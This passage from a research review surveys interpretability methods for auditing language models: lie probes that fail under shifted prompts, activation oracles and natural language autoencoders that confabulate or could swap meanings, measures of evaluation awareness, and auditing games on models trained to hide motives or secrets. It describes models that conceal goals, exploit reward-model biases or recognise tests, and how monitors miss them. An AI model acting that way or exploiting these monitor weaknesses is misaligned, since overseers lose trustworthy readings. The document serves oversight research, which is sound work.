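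Probes also did worse on arithmetic with each added operation. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The model may not have worked out the answer by the time it finished reading, since with one prompt even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59.

Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement greatly changed the truth directions. With the question added, a probe trained on two-operation sums scored 0.96 on simple facts, to which it had previously transferred poorly. Transfer to harder tasks stayed poor even with the question. Poulis and colleagues tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, read only the last token, and didn't check whether the models could answer the questions themselves. The harder statements were also longer, so length may account for part of the decline.

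These results look much worse than the 75% from the quirky models. This is most likely because the quirky models had been fine-tuned on the task that the probes were reading, whereas Llama had not been trained specifically to count German cities and may not have finished the count.

We don't have an equivalent test of readers that are themselves language models, such as activation oracles, but there is evidence on whether language models trained on easy problems get better at hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that training helped less as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that training Qwen models on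 802 simpler planning problems helped them with more complicated ones under every method tried except plain fine-tuning on example answers, which is how researchers usually train activation oracles.

### Lies of a different kind

A probe can fail when the motive for a false statement changes, even if the questions are no harder. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, and most also worked on some earlier tests of deception, such as concealing insider trading.

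Probes trained on the five kinds of statement failed on sycophancy, scoring about 0.55. The researchers asked the model an exam question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. That label is questionable, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have honestly changed its estimate, and a probe for lies should not flag an honest answer.

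That excuse does not apply to another test, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers therefore counted true statements as lies and false ones as compliance. With these labels, a probe that tracked truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked compliance would score close to 1. The probes scored around 0.55, so they tracked neither. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a model takes to be true, because an instruction to play a role is enough to hide it.

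When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as that domain's own probe. So a general truth direction exists, and the narrower training had missed it. But finding it took labelled examples from every domain, and this result doesn't show how well the probe would do on a domain left out of its training.

They also found a formula that predicts almost exactly how well a probe will transfer. If w_A is the direction learned on domain A, w_B the direction learned on domain B, and Σ describes how the activations in B vary together, the similarity is

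(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)].

This measure ignores differences between the directions that barely affect B's activations. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. An overseer can't use it to predict poor transfer in advance, though, because calculating w_B requires labels from the new domain.

Part of the problem may come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the raw version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. Developers might therefore make their models harder to probe without meaning to.

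Other researchers have found similar results with probes built to detect deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that a probe can be nearly perfect on data like its training data and worse than chance on other data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested eight earlier probes, including Apollo's and Did-You-Lie, on role-played characters who assert false things, and reports failures. The probes differed mainly in their training data. One that was trained on bare factual statements did poorly when the statements appeared inside a chat, so the researchers had to build a new version for chats.

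Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend that organisations give up on a universal detector, decide which deceptions worry them, and match a probe to each. Their best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception afterwards would have raised it by 0.108. The advice is sensible for familiar threats, but it leaves an auditor without a probe for a deception that nobody has thought of.

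A probe can also transfer well for the wrong reason. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on 12 facts from one subject, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. All the lies came from prompts that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, and all the honest answers came from short direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game instead of the lies. A fair test has to change the prompt format as well as the subject.

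### AlphaZero's chess concepts

People have learned something new from a network's internals at least once. AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already used probes to find many familiar human concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have. Since nobody could label those, they used the program's own preferences:

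1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagree about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker.
2. For each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and several lines that it rejects. Find a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v · z⁺ is higher than v · z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines. If the plan is to prevent something, reverse the inequality.
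3. Collect other positions where the same direction separates good lines from bad ones. Use some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right move, and keep the concept only if this version improves on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. Try to rebuild the direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games. Keep it only if AlphaZero's games always give the better match. This removed another 27.1%.

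They then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
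| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the cover around Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, White would have been losing.

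The gain is real but uncertain. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error is at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. They call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to expect strange moves. They checked for this kind of general improvement in the early version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

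The grandmasters also learned from the moves in puzzles chosen using the model's internals, and never had the concepts explained to them in words. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one concept in words and admit that their explanation may not capture it. Results from a different chess network suggest why this is hard. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which do more to produce the network's strong play.

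### Who can check the answer

The study didn't need labels because the rules of chess determine who wins, and AlphaZero had beaten strong opponents long before anyone looked for new concepts in it. A grandmaster who doubts the bishop move can test it by playing out the position. But the puzzles tested only whether the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned one of its mistakes would have been marked correct.

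Some questions outside chess have similar checks. If a reader reports that a model knows of a bug in a program, an engineer can try to trigger the bug. If it reports a forecast, we can wait to see whether the forecast comes true. We have no such check for whether a plan is honest, or whether the diamond shown on camera is really there. The method used to extract concepts from AlphaZero would find what distinguishes the plans a system prefers from those it rejects, so if the system preferred convincing fakes, the method would find what makes a fake convincing.

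The closest substitute is sandwiching, which Mallen and Belrose describe in their review of earlier work. Non-experts, or people working under some handicap, supervise a model that is more capable than they are. If experts know the right answers, researchers can train a reader on the non-experts' labels, including their mistakes, and check whether its answers match the experts' where the two groups disagree. This would distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator on real human errors, which experiments on quirky models can't do. It works only for questions the experts can answer. For harder questions, an overseer would have to extrapolate from how quickly the reader's accuracy fell as the questions got harder, and in the counting experiment it fell almost to chance between two cities and five.

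## Whether a reading reports the model's state or the reader's guess

A reader can give the right answer without finding it in the model. Suppose an activation oracle reports that a thief will take the diamond. It may have read this prediction from the predictor's activations, or it may have recovered only a few words from them, such as "night", "mask" and "ladder", and guessed the rest. Guessing would fail in the case that matters most, when everything visible suggests that the diamond is safe.

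A linear probe can compute little beyond what an activation already encodes, because it only takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds a constant. This simplicity can also make it miss information the model does represent. Suppose a model represents "safe" as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and "stolen" as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the answer depends on whether the signs match. A probe's score for an activation (h₁, h₂) is θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + b. Its scores for the two "safe" activations add up to 2b, and so do its scores for the two "stolen" ones. It therefore can't give positive scores to both "safe" activations and negative scores to both "stolen" ones.

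A language model reading the activations can learn to compare the signs, but the same ability could let it combine two hints into a conclusion that the model being studied never reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA's verbalizer could do this, and that researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to a description.

### Taking the activations away

Removing the activations is one way to find out what they contribute. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, repeated LatentQA's test on facts such as the sport LeBron James plays. They also gave an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B the question and the original phrase as plain text instead of activations. The copy averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, the same as the trained decoder. With Ministral-8B, plain text did better than the decoder,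 68% to 61%.

In a direct attempt at text inversion, one model learned to rebuild text from activations, and another answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This also averaged 64%. The decoder may not work this way, but its score on this test gives no reason to think it does anything more.

To separate the decoder's knowledge from the model's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on invented people with invented home countries, foods and sports. The decoder had not been trained on these people, and it got every question wrong. In another version, they used real foods and countries but shuffled them so that they no longer fitted the names. The decoder's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned. Finally, they trained the decoder, but not the model, on the facts. A decoder that reported only the model's knowledge would have had nothing to report,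 but this one gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Chance explains some of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

Activation oracles did somewhat better in the similar test described earlier, so broader training seems to help a reader go a little beyond what it already knows.

The best evidence that a reading reports the model's state comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language, giving it either the text or a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of a few activations from the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The same model answered in both cases, so the descriptions contained information that it couldn't report from the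 text.

The information was still in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 inferred it much more accurately than Qwen did. The NLA's training had also started with summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the NLA may have learned from them to detect such traits. The result is encouraging for cases where a model represents more than it can say, but it doesn't show that the NLA can find anything a more capable model couldn't infer from the same text.

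### Right theme, wrong details

Anyone can check an NLA's claims about the text that a model was processing, so these claims offer a way to measure confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and check them. They found three patterns:

- Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. On a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were at least related to the text.
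- Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstructed activation worse, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones.

The third pattern suggests a way to test a claim c in a description z:

cost of deleting c = ‖h − AR(z without c)‖² − ‖h − AR(z)‖².

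If removing a claim makes the reconstruction much worse, the reconstructor relied on that claim. But the results are noisy, so the test is weak evidence about any single claim. Repetition across neighbouring activations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share most of their context and a verbalizer could make the same wrong guess from each.

Reading for themes works well when an auditor wants ideas to investigate. It doesn't help much with the vault, because a description can have the right theme (a diamond on a pedestal in front of a camera) whether or not the diamond is there.

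Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs released by Anthropic. In each, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. Some of these claims may have been accurate statements about what the model expected next, which the text so far couldn't confirm.

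The same descriptions were informative enough that a language model reading only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The wrong names may help the reconstructor almost as much as the right one, because they still indicate that an unusual personal name belongs there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a sentence can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

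True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor then guesses left, its squared error is either 0 or 4, which averages 2. The same guess without the description has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove it. "Left or right" then helps because it rules out some of the directions that the noisy version leaves open. On three models, this slowed the growth of confabulation and kept substantial gains in usefulness.

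Another remedy is to check the claims during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a language model judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones for the last 50 rounds of training, and accuracy improved substantially. When the judge did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge was also told to ignore claims about the model's inner state, which it could not check. An auditor wants those claims most, and we don't know whether training on other claims makes claims about inner state more reliable.

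### Hidden codes and swapped meanings

Paraphrasing, shuffling and translating an NLA's descriptions revealed little sign of a private code between its two parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the small loss of FVE from these changes didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions from the descriptions or shortening them to two or three sentences reduced FVE more, but both changes delete information, so the larger losses aren't clear evidence of a code.

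These tests look for information hidden in the wording, but an NLA could also give ordinary words the wrong meanings. It could write "safe" whenever it should write "stolen", and the reverse, while its reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but a person who read the descriptions would believe the opposite of the truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such a swap.

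Denamganaï looked for private conventions by giving one NLA's descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with it. For an NLA built on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did as well as the original. For one built on Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, so this NLA had probably developed private conventions.

The main experiment tested whether descriptions help an overseer tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and several rivals that changed one or two claims. A monitor then ranked them using the NLA's description. The score was

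gain = (monitor's score − score with shuffled descriptions) / (perfect score − score with shuffled descriptions).

A language model that read the NLA's descriptions gained 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma. It gained 92–100% when it read the transcript instead, 19% with an activation oracle in place of the NLA, and at most 7% with the logit lens. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. NLA training rewards something close to that, but it doesn't require the verbalizer to rule out a similar but false account.

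An overseer who has the transcript doesn't need an NLA to check what is in it, so Denamganaï also tested something the transcript doesn't settle. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the monitor had to say whether the hint had caused the answer. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe on the activation, a simpler and less powerful reader than the NLA, could find this information, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little.

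### Descriptions without causes

Auditors often want to know why a model did something, and an accurate list of what it was representing may not tell them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on thousands of odd behaviours that turned up in ordinary use. In one, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", so the names had misled it.

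Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted from the transcript whether a proposed edit of this kind would change the behaviour. Some copies could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these copies predicted better than the one with only the transcript, and the same was true of predictors from OpenAI and Google.

The tools sometimes helped. In the randomNum case, the NLA's output mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the cause. At other times they missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

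Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. For example, the claim that a model "viewed" bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. Most of the behaviours in their test were simpler than those in system cards. More elaborate behaviour may leave clearer traces, but the failure on simple cases isn't encouraging.

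An audit of Opus 4.6 shows how a second method can confirm a reading. The researchers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced which internal features had influenced the answer and found the same thing. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

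### How questions and training mislead an oracle

An activation oracle has a further source of error because the question it is given can suggest an answer. Simple rewordings shifted oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked either "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle produced a made-up story about users choosing a memorable brand name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such fabrications harder to spot than an NLA's, since the oracle can fit them to the question.

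*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test that a useful oracle should pass easily. The oracle received activations from just before a model answered A or B and had to predict the answer. Its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. In another experiment, on topics that Chinese models lie about, the oracle answered more readily when it received no activations. Running an oracle without activations is therefore a useful control, because any answer it gives then must come from the question and its own knowledge.

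In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026) found that training an oracle on the model being audited made it worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked each oracle for the secret.

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Secret word named |
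|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% |
| Copy with a different secret | 71% |
| Copy with the same secret | 35% |

The oracle's blind spot was specific to one word. When a copy had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. A probe on the oracle's internals could still find the missing word, so the information had reached the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in a few middle layers restored much of its ability to name the word.

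Bersia and Gaintseva don't establish why this happens. Perhaps the secret was present in so many of the training activations that it never helped the oracle choose between answers, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The differences were smaller for copies that refused to discuss their secret, and the experiments covered only one small model and five words. Even so, an auditor who suspects that fine-tuning has given a model a secret should probably start with an oracle trained on the model from before fine-tuning.

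### Measuring suspicion of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Nobody can look up what the model believes, so researchers can't check a reader's answers against it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test. The NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

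To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each. They counted the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation, as judged by another language model. This judge agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 descriptions. The researchers then changed the situation in three ways that should raise or lower the model's suspicion:

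1. They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. For comparison, it flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, a programming tool, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Other controls came from user traffic, including conversations flagged as harmful, which might resemble a safety test.
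2. They steered the model. They took the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was undergoing testing and on a matched prompt without that statement, then added or subtracted this difference as the model worked. On all six evaluations tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
3. They made the tests more realistic. For example, they rewrote a chemistry exam question as a message from somebody who had just made the compound in a lab. On all 11 evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, though some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

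According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the study, the measure flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, and under 1% of ordinary user traffic.

The first and third comparisons don't rule out that the NLA is guessing, because the text changes along with the model's likely beliefs. The judge counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as signs of awareness. A verbalizer could recover the style of a problem from the activation, recognise a famous benchmark and name it, even if the model under study hadn't recognised it.

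Steering is better evidence because the prompt stays the same. But the steering added the difference at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the result mainly shows that the NLA recognises that direction. We would still need to know whether the direction represents suspicion when the model produces it without steering. All three results are consistent with the claim that the NLA detects awareness, and an explanation based on guessing would have to account for all of them.

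They support only the claim that the measure tends to rise when awareness should rise. They don't calibrate the measure, so a reading of 20% doesn't correspond to a known level of belief. The reading also depends heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of each other, the chance of at least one mistake among 50 would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With ten tokens, it would be about 10%.

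The measure can also come out too low. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned it, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside that passage didn't include the suspicion. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Such comparisons assume that the reader works equally well in each case, but training that rewards a model for how its readings look can make them less reliable.

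### Information a model can't put into words

A description in English can report only what somebody can express in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that a model uses it but can't describe it. For example, a model may be unable to name its own hidden trigger, although other methods can detect it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model might have the same gap. Training can close some of these gaps. In the tests on native language and historical period, the NLA's descriptions revealed traits that Qwen couldn't reliably report.

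*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, August 2026) studied how information gets into a form that a model can express. Each prompt had a table matching four languages to letters, a passage in one of the languages, and an instruction. One instruction was to give the letter for the passage's language, which required identifying the language. Another was to say whether the passage contained a question mark, for which the language was irrelevant. Qwen3.6-27B answered both correctly 94% of the time.

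A single linear probe reading the end of the prompt could identify the language under every instruction. Its accuracy was about 58% when the question was about the question mark and 81% when the model had to name the language, compared with at most 9% with shuffled labels. The J-lens ranked the language's name clearly higher when the task required it. The information was available either way, but the task affected how easily the model could put it into words.

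To find out how this happened, Mazaheri copied in activations from prompts with a passage in a different language, one layer at a time. Copying had by far the largest effect around layer 39 of 64, at least 17 times the effect at any layer below that region. Most of the effect came through attention. When the task didn't require knowing the language, attention at this layer carried much less information about it to the end of the prompt. The detailed results come mainly from one model.

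A strong reading doesn't mean that the model relies on the information. Mazaheri replaced three different components at layer 39. The replacements shifted the J-lens reading by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

The predictor in the vault only has to produce camera footage, so it may never gather its information about the diamond into a form that a lens or a verbalizer can express. A probe might still find that information. With a language model, the overseer could also ask about the diamond and read the activations at the reply, as the Did-You-Lie probe does. The question can lead the model to gather the information even if its answer is false.

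## Whether internals reveal hidden facts faster than questioning the model

An auditor with a few days to examine a model could build a tool to read its internals or question it directly. Questioning takes little preparation, so reading internals is worthwhile only if it reveals facts that questioning misses, or reveals the same facts sooner. Researchers have compared the two approaches by planting secrets in models and checking which methods recover them. Most of these studies fix the amount of effort and measure how often the auditor succeeds, rather than how long the auditor takes.

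Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its internals. Black-box methods include more than direct questions. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The auditor hopes the model learned in training to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant.

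### A secret word, a coded instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with a different secret word (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, May 2025). Each copy would give hints about its word but never write it or confirm a correct guess. The word appeared nowhere in the training data, so the copy had to infer it from examples of hints.

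The researchers looked for the word in the model's internals by applying the logit lens at layer 32 and averaging each token's probability over the whole reply. They removed words the model had written and took the top of the remaining list. They also tried the SAE features with the highest average activation. The table compares these methods with questioning.

| Method | Uses internals? | Right at least once in ten attempts | Right per attempt |
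|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | No | 0% | 0% |
| Elaborate trick prompts | No | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilled answer with no earlier conversation | No | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilled answer after three rounds of the game | No | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | No | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | Yes | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | Yes | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | Yes | 75% | 35% |
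| SAE, five guesses | Yes | 55% | 35% |

With one guess per attempt, methods that read the internals did much worse than the two best black-box methods. Cywiński and colleagues play down the success of guessing from hints, because a model hiding a goal might not give any. That is reasonable, but these models' replies did reveal the secret, so the experiment can't show that an auditor needs internals. The researchers also chose layer 32 because the secret word often showed up there. An auditor with a single unknown secret would need practice models to find out which layer to read.

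In October, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of secret. A copy of Llama 3.3 70B followed an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing the instruction. Copies of Gemma 2 9B gave advice that suited a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. The researchers gave it a description of the kind of secret to look for, the secret-keeper's reply, and the output of whichever method they were testing.

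On ordinary questions, words and features read from the model's internals raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same readouts from models without a secret mostly did not help, so the methods were detecting something specific to the models with secrets.

The researchers then compared both kinds of method on prompts that asked directly for the secret. Prefill attacks and user persona sampling recovered the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. White-box methods did better than reading the reply alone, but not as well as these attacks. A model can refuse a direct request without using its secret, so its activations during the refusal often don't contain it. An auditor who relies on internals still has to find questions that make the model use what it is hiding.

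Almost no method revealed the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Results improved notably when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

### Searching for a hidden motive

These auditors knew what kind of secret they were looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave auditors the harder problem of finding the motive behind a model's habits. They trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and asked users for tips.

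*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exercise in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in early versions of this exercise depended crucially on access to the training data. Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributed, and nobody can repeat the exercise after learning the answer.

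Researchers can have AI agents play the game as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that a single agent won 13% of the time, and that running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the win rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

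The interpretability tool in these runs, an SAE, worked only if its own training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE may be little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. In 2026, they repeated the game with an SAE and an NLA they had trained only on generic text. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented reward-model biases.

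Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and ran the NLA across the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases.

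If ten agents with the NLA worked independently, the chance that at least one would find the motive would be 72–80%, compared with about 26% if each agent's win rate were 3%. The auditor would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game. They showed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected those habits. The NLA helped agents find that idea, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. An auditor who wants a list of bad behaviours would therefore gain little from the NLA.

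Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and looked mainly there.

The NLA had some advantages that an auditor might lack in practice. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and the output of NLAs at a later layer didn't mention reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued.

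The verbalizer also began as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the fictional study. It might have detected chocolate in an activation and supplied the study from those weights. That would matter to an auditor who wanted to know what the audited model was representing while it wrote the recipe. It matters less for finding the motive, since the information came from the audited model's weights either way.

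### Why good tools don't always help an agent

Testing tools on a single planted motive shows little about which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it.

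Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. Without this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the others on about 9%. With the stronger method, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

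| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

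White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the average by three or four percentage points. This pattern is discouraging if the models most worth auditing are the ones that hide things best.

Some individual results were much better. On one of the easiest models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in one of 16 runs. Adding an SAE raised this to eight, and adding an activation oracle raised it to 14. But two black-box tools with helper models reached 15.

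Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped find this. When the agent used persona sampling, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools used activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour.

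Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether a tool's output contained useful evidence when no agent was involved. A tool could pass this test and still not help an agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations:

- Agents don't use the tool enough. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.
- Noisy tools distract them. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.
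- Agents don't turn evidence into the right hypothesis. On a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE showed features for competitive programming. The agents responded with general coding questions and missed the cheating.

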